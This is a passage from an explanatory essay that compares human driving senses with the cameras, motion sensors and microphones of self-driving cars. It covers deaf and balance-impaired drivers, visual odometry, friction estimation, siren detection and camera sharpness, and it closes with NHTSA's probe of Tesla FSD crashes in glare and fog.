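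FMCSA's *Investigating the Safety and Training of Commercial Motor Vehicle Operation* (2024) reviewed the literature again and interviewed audiologists, experts on Deaf culture and staff at driving schools. It found no clear evidence that deaf truck drivers crash more, but too little data to measure the risk. Most of the schools found that, after some trial and error with their first deaf student, training took no longer and was no harder than usual. Some of the experts worried about misunderstandings between deaf drivers and the police, which would be a real problem but is unrelated to sensing the road.

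The National Association of the Deaf has asked FMCSA to drop its hearing rule for truck drivers. According to FreightWaves' *Should FMCSA lift restrictions on deaf drivers?*, major trucking organisations, state licensing agencies and an influential medical group did not support the petition. The rule's survival is weak evidence that truck drivers need to hear. The research gives little support for a blanket ban, but it cannot rule out a moderate risk, and a heavy truck can do more damage than a car in a crash.

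### Driving without balance

People with bilateral vestibulopathy have lost most or all function in the balance organs of both ears, so their driving can help test whether drivers need those organs. MacDougall, Moore and colleagues (*On-road assessment of driving performance in bilateral vestibular-deficient patients*, 2009) tested such patients in real traffic. They recorded where the drivers looked, how steady their gaze was and how they moved their heads while changing lanes, cornering, pulling into traffic and parking. The patients differed little from people of the same age with normal balance. The researchers concluded that a person can drive well with little or no inner-ear balance function.

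That is a strong result for ordinary manoeuvres, but a test drive seldom includes a skid or a violent gust, which is when the laboratory steering experiments suggest that felt motion helps most. People with this condition have lost their most sensitive means of detecting motion, but they still feel the car through the seat, the wheel and the muscles of the neck.

Moyaert et al. (2026), in *Assessment of self-reported driving ability in patients with bilateral vestibulopathy*, questioned 20 adults with the condition. Most had little trouble driving by day on familiar roads but found it harder at night, in bad weather, on uneven surfaces or while doing something else at the same time. Only one blamed an accident on the condition. *Bilateral vestibulopathy* reports interviews with 18 patients, 56% of whom said that driving a car made their symptoms worse. They also found that many activities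 became slower or took more attention, and they avoided some of them.

Night and bad weather are also hard for drivers with healthy ears, especially older ones, and Moyaert's team had no comparison group. The pattern still makes sense, because drivers with normal balance can rely on the inner ear when they see less well, and these patients cannot.

For people without working balance organs, the difficulty of driving is partly visual. These organs control the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, so without them the view blurs on a bumpy road or during a quick glance over the shoulder. Someone who drives badly because of this blur may not need extra information about the car's motion.

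There is little crash data on drivers with inner-ear disorders. *Driving disability and dizziness* (2003) compared interviews with people who had various inner-ear disorders and people who had none. The patients said they drove less well, particularly when they could see less, but they reported about as many crashes and traffic citations as the others. ECRI Institute reviewed what appears to be the same study and drew no conclusion because the researchers had not published the crash figures. A larger analysis, *Vestibular Dysfunction and Difficulty with Driving*, used American health surveys from 2001 to 2004. People who did badly on a balance test and had symptoms had four times the odds of reporting difficulty with driving. The surveys did not measure crashes, and a cautious driver may find driving hard and still be safe.

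MacDougall's team suggested that people who have lost their sense of balance on one side may have more trouble driving than people who have lost it on both. When one ear is failing, the mismatch between the two sides can give the brain a false signal that the body is turning. *Motorist's Disorientation Syndrome*, a review of a rare complaint, describes drivers who feel that the car is veering off the road or about to roll over on a bend. Such drivers may correct a movement that isn't happening, and some of them gave up driving. Not all of them have a damaged inner ear, and the review suggests that some rely too heavily on what they see.

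### Ian Waterman

Ian Waterman lost touch and body sense from the neck down at 19, after a viral infection. Jonathan Cole, a neurophysiologist who has worked with him since the mid-1980s, describes his life in *Movement without touch* (Oxford University Press, 2016). Waterman can still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that move his muscles work, but he does not know where his limbs are unless he looks at them. He taught himself to walk again by watching his body and thinking through each movement, and he falls over if the lights fail.

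Waterman also drives. In Radiolab's *The Butcher's Assistant* (2010), he said he had an automatic Mercedes with hand controls, which he called the only real concession to his disability. He said he could react as quickly as anybody else and managed by planning ahead. Cole joked that Waterman usually drove faster than other people.

Evans's (2004) account of steering in *Driver performance* helps explain how this is possible. A driver turns the wheel, sees what the car does and adjusts. Experienced drivers who switch to a car with more or less responsive steering hardly notice how far they are turning the wheel, because they keep turning it until the car goes where they want. The view through the windscreen therefore gives Waterman some of the feedback that his arms cannot. Hand controls presumably help because his hands, unlike his feet, are easy to see.

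Waterman's driving is good evidence that a person can drive without feeling the wheel, the pedals or the seat, but much weaker evidence that a person can drive without sensing motion. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, his balance organs work and he has normal feeling in his neck muscles, so he can still sense when the car brakes or swerves. He can also hear. The same research describes a woman known as GL, whose loss of feeling extends to her neck muscles and who never regained the ability to walk unaided. Waterman's success does not show that everyone with the condition could drive.

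Cole knew of about six people in the world with such a loss, too few to calculate a crash rate. Many people with an artificial leg also drive, some with adapted controls, but their driving is a weaker test than Waterman's because they still feel the car through the rest of the body.

### Sight is the exception

People must be able to see to get a driving licence. Visual acuity is the most common eyesight requirement in licensing rules worldwide. According to Xu and colleagues, most jurisdictions require about 20/40 in the better eye for an unrestricted private licence, meaning the driver can read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 40.

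Among licensed drivers, though, small differences in acuity predict crashes poorly. Evans reports that decades of studies found no clear relationship. One reason may be that the licensing test keeps people with very poor acuity off the road, so the studies don't include them. Another is that reading black letters on a white chart is unlike spotting a pedestrian in dark clothes. Losing part of the visual field and having poor contrast sensitivity are both better predictors of crashes. Several studies have also linked cataract surgery to fewer crashes.

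Partial loss of sight can be manageable too. Evans describes the effect of losing the use of one eye as modest and uncertain, and US regulators allow some one-eyed people to drive interstate trucks. Some people who have lost part of their visual field learn to scan the missing side. But a totally blind person cannot drive safely, because hearing, touch and balance, even together, cannot show where the road goes.

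This contrast supports the premise that sight is the main sense for driving, but it does not show that sight is enough by itself, because every driver described so far could also use other senses. Deaf drivers feel the car move, Waterman can hear and has a working sense of balance, and people with vestibular loss feel the seat and hear the engine.

Evidence that drivers can manage without any one of these senses does not show that they can manage without all of them, because the senses may back each other up. A deaf driver who relies more on vibration, as Austroads suggests, would lose that substitute if he also lost feeling below the neck, like Waterman.

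Some deaf drivers probably also lack a sense of balance, because the organs of hearing and balance are both in the inner ear and some illnesses damage both. Coppin and Peck wanted to compare people who were born deaf with people who became deaf later, which might have helped to separate deaf drivers who lack a sense of balance from those who have one.

Drivers also choose when to drive. Someone who stays home on wet nights will have fewer crashes, so a low crash count may reflect easier trips as much as safe driving. Matching people by yearly mileage, as Coppin and Peck did, does not remove this problem, because a mile on an icy road at night is more dangerous than a mile on a dry road at noon.

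### Driving by video

Remote drivers do without several senses at once. A remote driver sits at a desk, watches live video from a car's cameras and controls the car with a steering wheel and pedals. The German company Vay, for example, uses remote drivers to bring rental cars to customers in Las Vegas. The driver's balance organs and skin get no information about the car, because the desk doesn't move. This is the closest human driving comes to a self-driving car that has only cameras.

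Driving a simulator with a fixed seat is similar to driving a car remotely, but without the danger. Simulator results on lane changes and gusts suggest that remote drivers can handle routine steering but may correct for sudden disturbances about a tenth of a second later than they would in the car.

Remote driving is an imperfect comparison with a driverless car because the video takes time to reach the driver, and the steering command takes time to travel back. If the picture arrives 0.2 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h has moved 2.8 metres in the meantime. A computer inside the car does not have this delay. Remote drivers may also see less than they would from the driver's seat if the picture is narrow or blurred.

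A poor safety record would therefore be hard to interpret, because network problems might have caused it. A good record over many millions of miles would be strong evidence that people can drive safely without feeling the car. It would only show that sight alone is enough if the remote drivers also worked without sound.

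## Can a car recover that information from cameras, motion sensors and microphones?

A remote driver misses whatever the video leaves out, but a computer in the car can also use motion sensors and microphones. How much it needs them varies by cue, depending on what the camera images already contain.

### Measuring the car's own movement

Optic flow also contains most of what a driver feels about the car's movement, and software can extract it using visual odometry. The software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a window or a crack in the road, and finds them in the next. It then searches for the single camera movement that best explains all the shifts, and discards points that don't fit, usually because they belong to other moving vehicles. A turn shifts near and far points alike, while forward movement shifts near points more, so the software can separate the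 two. The same calculation also gives the distances of the points.

One camera, though, gives those distances only relative to one another. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears in the image at x = f·X/Z, where f is the focal length of the lens. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a car doing 50 km/h down an ordinary street would produce the same video as a car doing 100 km/h down a street twice the size. This scale ambiguity does not affect the rate of turn or the direction of travel, which involve no lengths.

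A single piece of information in real units is enough to remove the ambiguity (*Ground Plane based Absolute Scale Estimation for Monocular Visual Odometry*, 2019), and a car can get one from several sources.

| Source of scale | What it supplies | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera at a known spacing | Distance, from the small difference between the two views | Far-off points, where the difference is tiny |
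| Wheel-speed sensors | Distance rolled between two images | Slipping or spinning wheels |
| IMU | Acceleration in metres per second squared | Steady speed on a straight road |
| Known height of the camera | The true distance from the camera down to the road surface | Bumps, heavy loads, a road hidden by traffic |
| Objects of familiar size | The true width of a car or a lane | Objects of unusual size |

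Wheel-speed sensors are the simplest remedy, and cars with anti-lock brakes already have them. Suppose two images taken a tenth of a second apart show that a lamp post is 20 times as far away as the distance the car moved between them. If the sensors show a speed of 15 metres per second, the car moved 1.5 metres, so the lamp post is 30 metres away.

Two cameras can measure distances in metres without moving. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019) gives this as the only real difference between one-camera and two-camera odometry. If the cameras are 20 cm apart and the focal length is 2,000 pixels, the positions of a point 20 metres away differ by 20 pixels between the two images. At 200 metres the difference is only 2 pixels, so a one-pixel error makes the distance estimate unreliable.

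An IMU's accelerometer registers the car's acceleration together with gravity and a small instrument error. If the images show the car gaining one unit per second every second, and the accelerometer reads 2 m/s² after software subtracts gravity, then one unit is two metres. At a steady speed the images show no acceleration and the accelerometer registers only gravity, so any scale would fit. *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026) shows that information about scale is missing if, and only if, the car isn't accelerating. The otoliths of the inner ear have the same limitation. Motorways are the worst case, because cars there often hold a steady speed, and at high speed each point leaves the view after a few frames and errors build up faster. Wheel sensors work well on motorways, since the tyres of a cruising car hardly slip.

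Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate and Robust Scale Recovery for Monocular Visual Odometry*, relied on the height of the camera instead. Their software finds points on the road surface, pools them over several frames, and compares the camera height it calculates with the real height. It was among the most accurate methods of its time on KITTI, a standard set of recordings from a car. The method assumes that the camera height never changes. If the camera normally sits 1.4 metres above the road and a full boot lowers it by 5 cm, the calculated distances and speeds will be nearly 4% too high.

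Engineers usually combine these sources. An IMU used alone drifts, and a constant error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimated position 2.5 metres out after ten seconds. *Robust tightly coupled pose estimation* (2020) describes designs that predict the vehicle's position from wheel speed and rotation, then use images to correct the prediction. Liu and colleagues fitted their steering data with a model of an ideal driver that has the same structure, in which felt motion arrives early and sight corrects it.

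### How slippery is the road?

Drivers can feel a tyre losing its grip, and this cue is harder to replace. The force between tyre and road can be at most μ times the car's weight, where μ is the friction coefficient. A braking car can therefore slow down at no more than μg, with g = 9.81 m/s², and its shortest stopping distance from speed v is

d = v² / (2μg).

On dry asphalt, where the friction coefficient μ is about 0.8, a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) needs about 49 metres to stop. On packed snow, where μ is around 0.2, it needs about 197 metres. Each second of delay before the brakes engage adds 28 metres on either surface. To stop within 49 metres on the snow, the car could be going no faster than 50 km/h.

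A camera can detect snow, standing water or spray behind a lorry, and software can assign a typical friction coefficient (μ) to each. The camera cannot measure μ, which also depends on temperature, the tyres and the depth of the water. Wet asphalt and asphalt under thin clear ice can look almost the same. An outside thermometer helps tell them apart but is not conclusive.

Images can also show other vehicles sliding. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a conference talk, Elluswamy showed a Tesla braking for a spinning car before it hit the barrier. He put the braking at roughly 4 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient (μ) of at least 0.4. On packed snow the tyres could have delivered only half as much braking, so the Tesla would have had to leave a longer gap beforehand.

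The tyres provide the measurement. During braking a wheel turns slightly slower than the road passes beneath it, and engineers define slip as (v − ωr)/v, where v is the car's speed, ω the wheel's rate of rotation and r its radius. For small slips the braking force rises in proportion to the slip, and how steeply it rises depends partly on the surface. According to *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026), software can use this slope to classify road conditions, but the estimates are noisy in gentle driving and the slope doesn't always match the friction. Gentle driving produces little slip, which is hard to measure accurately. At 100 km/h a slip of 1% is a difference of 0.28 m/s between two large speeds, and a 4% error in v would be four times as large.

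A more basic difficulty is that a car can hardly observe grip until its tyres reach their peak force. Braking gently at 1 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.1, which both dry asphalt and snow can provide, so the car can infer only that the available coefficient is at least 0.1.

*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) presents a method based on this limit. It treats the car as a single body, calculates how much friction the car is using at each moment, and takes the highest value reached without slipping as the estimate of μ. That suits a racing car, which comes close to the limit of grip in every bend. A robotaxi with passengers should rarely do so, and its estimate would therefore be far too low. The estimate also cannot fall when the car reaches a slipperier stretch, because it is a running maximum.

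The 2026 friction-mapping work avoids part of the problem by using the car's recorded data to estimate grip along the whole route after the drive. A fleet could use such maps to warn the next car, though they can be out of date within an hour if ice forms.

Once a skid begins, an IMU detects it well. A car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres, travelling at 20 m/s with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees, should rotate at about 14 degrees per second if the tyres grip. If μ is 0.2, it cannot rotate faster than about 5.6 degrees per second. A rotation sensor detects the shortfall at once, and the car can use it to estimate μ. Electronic stability control, which American rules have required in new cars since the 2012 model year, makes this comparison and brakes individual wheels to correct the slide.

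Neither a driver nor a car can feel ice before reaching it, so both have to guess from what they see and slow down. Some operators avoid icy roads altogether. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, but its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) excludes snow, freezing rain, and icy or very wet roads from its driverless service. Waymo is moving towards harsher winters with its latest vehicles and credits their radar with better performance in snow. Radar should help the cars detect obstacles sooner, but it does not improve the tyres' grip.

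### Sirens and cars around the corner

A camera cannot see an ambulance hidden behind a building, but microphones can pick up its siren. Two microphones can also measure the siren's direction, because sound from the side reaches the nearer one first. If they are a metre apart and the siren is 30 degrees off straight ahead, the delay is about 1.5 milliseconds, which is easy to measure. Telling front from back requires a third microphone.

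Waymo (2017) said its minivans could detect sounds from twice as far away as with its previous sensors, and that it was teaching the software to judge a siren's direction so the car could pull over for a fire engine behind it and yield at a junction to one ahead. The sixth-generation system that Waymo (2024) announced has an array of outside microphones along with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. The microphones are placed around the roof dome, where they pick up less wind noise. Waymo (2026) says the car can "often" locate a siren before it can see the vehicle, but gives no figure for how often or how much earlier.

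Ordinary cars are harder to detect by sound than sirens, which are designed to be heard. In *Hearing What You Cannot See* (2020), Schulz, Mattar and colleagues tried to detect cars approaching from behind blind corners by the noise of their tyres and engines. They mounted 56 microphones, costing about a dollar each, on the roof of a Toyota Prius and recorded at five T-junctions in the centre of Delft. For each recording, the software had to decide whether a car was coming from the left, coming from the right, already in view, or absent.

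Picking the direction of the loudest sound does not work, because when a car is hidden on the right, the loudest sound is often its echo from the wall on the left. Schulz and colleagues therefore used the whole pattern of sound. They split one second of sound into two halves, measured how much energy arrived from each of 30 directions in each half, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting 60 numbers.

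| Test | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Parked, full sound pattern | 0.92 |
| Parked, loudest direction only (without the "no car" cases) | 0.64 |
| Parked, camera-based detector | 0.60 |
| Moving at about 15 km/h, more enclosed junctions | 0.84 |
| Moving at about 15 km/h, all junctions | 0.76 |
| Moving, trained on one kind of junction and tested on the other | 0.53–0.56 |

In a separate test with the Prius parked, the sound-based system reached the camera's best accuracy more than a second before the camera did. That extra time is useful because a car approaching at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second.

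The last row of the table matters most for a robotaxi. Always answering "already in view" would have been right about a third of the time. The system did better than that, so it had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar streets, but not enough to rely on. The test was easier than real traffic in some ways, because most of the recordings used the same Škoda and there was no other motor traffic at the junctions. It was harder in another, because the Prius's own petrol engine was running in about 70% of the moving recordings, and an electric robotaxi would be quieter. Tyre noise makes electric cars about as loud as petrol ones at 20 to 30 km/h, so hidden electric cars are less of a problem than they seem. The system also doesn't need all 56 microphones, since the best arrangement of seven did about as well.

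Development has continued in industry. *Beyond Photons* (2026), an engineer's account of a system first built at the company Reality AI, describes trials with simulated sirens in a warehouse, on busy streets and in open areas with traffic noise. Detecting sirens is the nearer commercial goal because they are loud and sound much the same everywhere.

Tesla uses microphones inside the car to detect sirens. The company's briefing for its Austin robotaxi launch, quoted by the technology news site Notebookcheck, says sound detection lets the car react to a nearby siren and yield to emergency vehicles. The cabin microphones stay on for this purpose. Most Teslas have one microphone inside and none outside, according to Teslarati, a Tesla news site. The newer Model Y has several, also inside, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Display Emergency Vehicle Alert When Vehicle Hears Siren*. The Autopian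 reproduces a passage from the first responders' guide to the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which says the car detects an emergency vehicle following it with lights and siren on and pulls over at the first safe place.

A single microphone behind closed windows can detect a nearby siren but is poor at locating it. The cameras have to find the vehicle, which they can't do until it comes into view. Waymo's arrangement is better in principle. The evidence for Zoox is thinner. *Zoox Perception Stack*, a private compilation, lists an outside microphone array for detecting sirens and their direction.

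It is unclear how much this matters for safety, because deaf drivers do not clearly crash more often than other drivers. But crash records don't include the seconds an ambulance loses behind a car that fails to move over, and that delay can harm the patient.

### What a "camera-only" car carries

Modern cars have wheel-speed sensors, a steering-angle sensor and an IMU even without a self-driving computer, because stability control needs them. Tesla's driving network also takes input from such sensors. The slides for Elluswamy's 2025 talk listed IMU readings at 100 measurements a second and audio at 48,000 samples a second.

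These inputs contain far less data than the video. Thirty seconds of video from the car's five-megapixel cameras comes to about two billion tokens (the small chunks into which a network divides its input), which the network has to reduce to two outputs, the next steering movement and the next acceleration. Thirty seconds of speed readings at 100 a second is only 3,000 numbers. The speed readings are still useful because a network that receives them doesn't have to work out the car's speed from the pixels and is less affected by scale ambiguity. Elluswamy gave no figure for how much worse the network would drive without the extra inputs.

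### Racing from images

Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained a network at Sony to drive against the clock in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo 7. Ten times a second, the network received one colour image of the view ahead, only 64 by 64 pixels, and 17 numbers giving the car's velocity, acceleration and rotation, and its recent steering, throttle and brake commands. A real car could get all of those numbers from its own instruments.

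The driving network never received the exact shape of the track, although a second network that scored its choices during training did. More than 130,000 people had set times on each of three courses under the same conditions. The driving network beat the fastest of those times in 94% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa.

The team then removed inputs one at a time. Without the images, the network could not drive at all. Without the velocity readings, it could still drive, but more slowly. The test was a little unfair to vision, because the network had no memory and saw only one still image at a time, which doesn't show movement. Several frames in a row might have replaced the missing velocity readings, so Vasco and colleagues proposed trying networks with memory.

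The human record-holders sat at home in front of a screen. They could hear the engine, and some may have felt forces through a game wheel, but none of them felt the car brake or slide. The network had acceleration data that they lacked.

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) added opponents and gave the network a memory so that it could keep track of cars that had left its view (*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*). Using camera views and on-board sensor data, the network consistently outperformed the game's built-in drivers.

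Both results come from a simulator, and racing is a narrow skill. The 2024 network practised each course in dry conditions until it had in effect memorised the grip, and it drove significantly worse when the time of day changed the light. It faced no pedestrians, junctions or sirens. But the experiments show that a small image and a few motion readings are enough to control a car at the limit of its tyres, where feel seems to matter most to human drivers.

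### What the other senses do not supply

Most Teslas have all the instruments that correspond to a driver's senses other than vision, except outside microphones. These would cost a dollar each, which is negligible next to the price of a car, and a critic could fairly ask Tesla to add them given the evidence about sound.

None of this is an argument for lidar or radar, which match no human sense. Lidar would resolve the scale ambiguity immediately, but a wheel sensor resolves it too, at least for stationary objects.

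Visual odometry finds the distance of a point by assuming that the point stayed still while the camera moved, so this method fails for moving objects. If a car ahead is travelling at the same speed as the camera, its image neither grows nor shifts, and it looks the same as a car twice the size at twice the distance. Knowing the camera's own speed exactly does not help. The software needs a second camera, a good estimate of the car's size, or a clear view of where its tyres meet the road, which the crest of a hill or another car can hide.

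Lidar and radar would measure the distance to another car directly. Human drivers judge it by eye, because balance and touch respond only to the driver's own car and hearing gives only a rough idea of how far away another car is. The case for lidar and radar begins with how well a camera or an eye can judge that distance.

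## Do car cameras see as well as human eyes?

The brain or a computer judges a car's distance partly from the size of its image, so a sharper image gives a better estimate. At 100 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide takes up about one degree of the view. If a camera has 60 pixels per degree, misplacing the car's edge by one pixel changes the estimated distance by less than 2 metres. With 26 pixels per degree, the same mistake changes it by nearly 4 metres. Sharpness is therefore a good first test of whether cameras give a computer what eyes give the brain.

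### Sharpness

A person with 20/20 sight can just read letters whose strokes are one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) wide. To show those letters, an image needs about one pixel for each stroke and one for each gap, or 60 pixels per degree. A person with 20/40 sight, the usual minimum for a driving licence, needs strokes twice as wide, which corresponds to 30 pixels per degree.

A camera's average sharpness is its image width in pixels divided by the angle its lens covers. In Teslas with Hardware 3, an older set of self-driving equipment, the main front camera is 1,280 pixels wide and covers about 50 degrees. That gives 26 pixels per degree, slightly worse than the licensing standard. A second front camera covers about 35 degrees, which gives 37 pixels per degree.

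Newer sensors have many more pixels. The research car in *X-CAR* (2022) first used cameras that spread 1,920 pixels over 200 degrees, and the team later added cameras with narrower views and a sensor 2,880 pixels wide. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes leading eight-megapixel car sensors, which are usually 3,840 pixels wide. The table shows how these sensors would perform behind typical lenses.

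| Eye or camera | Pixels per degree | Pixels across a pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Eye with 20/20 sight | 60 | 17 |
| Eye with 20/40 sight | 30 | 9 |
| X-CAR's first camera, 200° | 10 | 3 |
| Tesla Hardware 3 main front camera, 50° | 26 | 7 |
| Tesla Hardware 3 narrow front camera, 35° | 37 | 10 |
| Five-megapixel sensor, 50° lens | 58 | 17 |
| Eight-megapixel sensor, 30° lens | 128 | 37 |

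Tesla's current cameras have about five megapixels. If the main front camera still covers about 50 degrees, it is roughly as sharp as an eye with 20/20 sight.

The camera figures are upper limits, because lens blur, electronic noise and movement all reduce the detail in the picture. The figure for the eye is approximate. *Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017), a University of Michigan comparison of human and machine sensing, puts the eye's resolution at about 0.02 degrees, or 50 pixels per degree. According to *Human Eye Visual Hyperacuity* (2017), the centre of the retina has up to 147,000 cones (the cells that detect colour and detail) per square millimetre. That works out at about 110 cones per degree, so a person with excellent sight can read letters well below the 20/20 line.

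### The eye is sharp only at its centre

Cones are this dense only in the fovea, a tiny pit at the centre of the retina. Vision scientists often approximate the loss of sharpness away from the centre as

sharpness = 60 / (1 + E/2.3) pixels per degree,

where E is the angle in degrees from the point a person is looking at. Sharpness halves at 2.3 degrees, which is little more than the width of a thumb at arm's length. At 10 degrees the eye has the equivalent of about 11 pixels per degree, and at 30 degrees about 4. By this formula, the Hardware 3 main camera is sharper than a 20/20 eye everywhere more than about 3 degrees from the driver's point of gaze. Even X-CAR's 200-degree camera is sharper beyond about 12 degrees.

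People seldom notice how little of a scene they see clearly at any moment. The eyes jump to a new point about three times a second, and the brain combines these glimpses into what feels like one sharp scene. Each eye also has a blind spot about 15 degrees to the side, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. It is roughly 5 degrees wide, or more than a metre and a half at 20 metres. The other eye normally covers it, but even with one eye shut people see no hole, because the brain fills it in with the surrounding pattern.

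The eye needs only a small sharp area because it can point that area anywhere, but a fixed camera needs enough pixels in every direction that might matter. Matching a 20/20 eye all the way round the car, in a band 40 degrees high, would take 21,600 by 2,400 pixels, or about 52 million. Eight five-megapixel cameras, roughly what a recent Tesla carries, have 40 million. Fixed cameras have the advantage of covering all these directions at once, so the computer doesn't have to aim them.

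Schoettle puts the field that both eyes share at about 120 degrees, so a driver has to turn to see behind. He also cites the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1951 listed repetitive tasks that need constant vigilance among those that machines do better than people. A driver checking a mirror sees the road ahead only with blurred peripheral vision, and drivers sometimes fail to look at all. Cameras have a clear advantage in field of view and vigilance, but it helps only if the software recognises what they record.

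### Bright light

Low sun and tunnel exits put very bright and very dark areas in the same view. A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. *Human Eye Visual Hyperacuity* compared the eye with cameras of 53 to 73 dB (ratios of roughly 450:1 to 4,500:1) and found that the eye has a far wider dynamic range.

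That comparison favours the eye, because it counts the eye's whole range, from near-darkness to full daylight. The eye needs up to half an hour to adapt fully from one to the other. At any one moment its range is much smaller, probably several thousand to one. The car sensors in *X-CAR* and *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* have an advertised range of 120 dB, or a million to one. Good car cameras have probably overtaken the eye's range at any one moment since 2017.

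Cameras usually achieve a wide dynamic range by combining long and short exposures. LED traffic lights flash too fast for people to notice, but a short exposure can fall between flashes and show a lit signal as dark. The sensor in X-CAR's newer cameras has a feature that corrects for this.

Cameras also recover from glare faster than human eyes. A camera can reset its exposure in a fraction of a second, while a driver dazzled by oncoming headlights may need several seconds to see normally again. At 90 km/h, a car covers 75 metres in three seconds.

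Even a camera with a large dynamic range loses contrast when sunlight scatters in its lens or on a dirty windscreen. Suppose that during one exposure each pixel receives 200 photons from a pedestrian's dark coat and 400 from the road behind it, a contrast of 50%. If scattered sunlight adds 4,000 photons to each pixel, the totals become 4,200 and 4,400, and the contrast drops below 5%. Scattered light also lowers contrast in the eye, especially in older people, whose lenses scatter more light.

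Unlike a fixed camera, a driver can reduce glare by lowering the visor, putting on sunglasses or moving their head until the mirror blocks the sun.

### Night

Schoettle estimated that a driver can see a pedestrian at 1,000 metres or more in daylight, but at only about 75 metres at night with dipped headlights. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard on dry asphalt can stop within 75 metres only if travelling at about 88 km/h or less. Many people drive faster than that on unlit roads.

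Schoettle rated human sight in the dark "poor" and cameras "fair", in ratings reproduced by Automotive Fleet. The ratings did not settle whether cameras see as well as human eyes, given Musk's admission about robotaxis and pets.

Larger pixels help a camera collect more light at night but reduce its resolution, as *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) explains. A longer exposure also collects more light, but it blurs the picture. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the view shifts by 0.4 degrees. That smears each point over 10 pixels in the Hardware 3 main camera and 23 in a newer camera with 58 pixels per degree. The newer camera therefore loses much of its sharpness in a night-time turn.

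Cameras can also use light that people cannot see, such as near-infrared. *Project AutoVision* (2018) describes a pickup truck fitted with near-infrared cameras and lamps, which light up the road without dazzling other drivers. These cameras are more sensitive than colour cameras, but a car still needs colour to read traffic lights. The eye loses most of its colour vision in very dim light, though headlamps and street lighting usually provide enough light for a driver to tell red from green.

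### Distance and approaching cars

A driver's two eyes are only about 6.3 centimetres apart, which limits how far away they can judge distance well. If *b* is the spacing, *Z* the distance of an object and *δ* the smallest difference in angle that a person or computer can detect, the error in the distance is about

ΔZ = Z² δ / b.

A person who can detect a difference of 20 arcseconds between the two eyes' views would misjudge distance by about 1.4 metres at 30 metres and 15 metres at 100 metres. Two eyes therefore help with parking and close traffic but add little on a motorway. Two cameras 20 centimetres apart, with 58 pixels per degree and software that matches points to a quarter of a pixel, would be about 4 metres out at 100 metres. Spacing them a metre apart would reduce the error to less than a metre. *Project AutoVision* used widely spaced front cameras because a fast car needs accurate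 distances far ahead.

A car's growing image also shows that it is getting closer. The angular width of an object of width *W*, closing at speed *v* from distance *Z*, grows by about Wv/Z² radians per second. People generally need a rate of about 0.003 radians per second to notice the growth. A car 1.8 metres wide closing at 20 m/s reaches that rate at about 110 metres, five and a half seconds before a collision. At that rate, its image in the Hardware 3 main camera widens by about two pixels every half second, which good tracking software can measure. Schoettle rated eyes and cameras as "fair" at estimating distance, and lidar and radar as "good".

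### Behind the windscreen

A raindrop on the windscreen is a small blur to a driver. A drop 3 millimetres wide covers a quarter of a degree when it is 70 centimetres from the eye, and the other eye sees past it. The same drop a centimetre in front of a camera lens can cover much of the picture. Tesla puts its front cameras behind the part of the windscreen that the wipers clean, but its side and rear cameras have no wipers. A driver can also lean forward to see round a roof pillar, or get out and clean the glass. Cameras need other remedies, such as a small wiper, a washer or a second camera with an overlapping view, but these are fairly simple to engineer.

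Fog reduces contrast before light reaches an eye or a camera. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps about 5% of its contrast. With a visibility of 100 metres, the object keeps about 22% at 50 metres. A low-noise camera might detect a fainter difference than a person can, but Schoettle rated cameras "poor" in bad weather and human sight "fair". Crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving suggest that poor visibility is still a problem for cameras.

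### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving on 17 October 2024. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), it identified four crashes in which a Tesla using the system had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. Notebookcheck's *Tesla Model Y pedestrian fatality crash probed for FSD performance* gives the places and dates:

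| Place | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rimrock, Arizona | November 2023 | A Model Y killed a pedestrian |
| Nipton, California | January 2024 | A Model 3 hit another car |
| Red Mills, Virginia | March 2024 | A Model 3 hit another car |
| Collinsville, Ohio | May 2024 | A Model 3 crash caused a minor injury |

The Arizona crash followed another collision that had blocked a motorway lane. According to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, 71-year-old Johna Story had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic when the Tesla hit her at high speed. Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reported that police said the sun had been in the Tesla driver's eyes and did not charge him. Police also said that glare had contributed to the first collision. The cameras and human eyes both failed in the glare that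 evening. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case ended in a settlement whose terms are not public.

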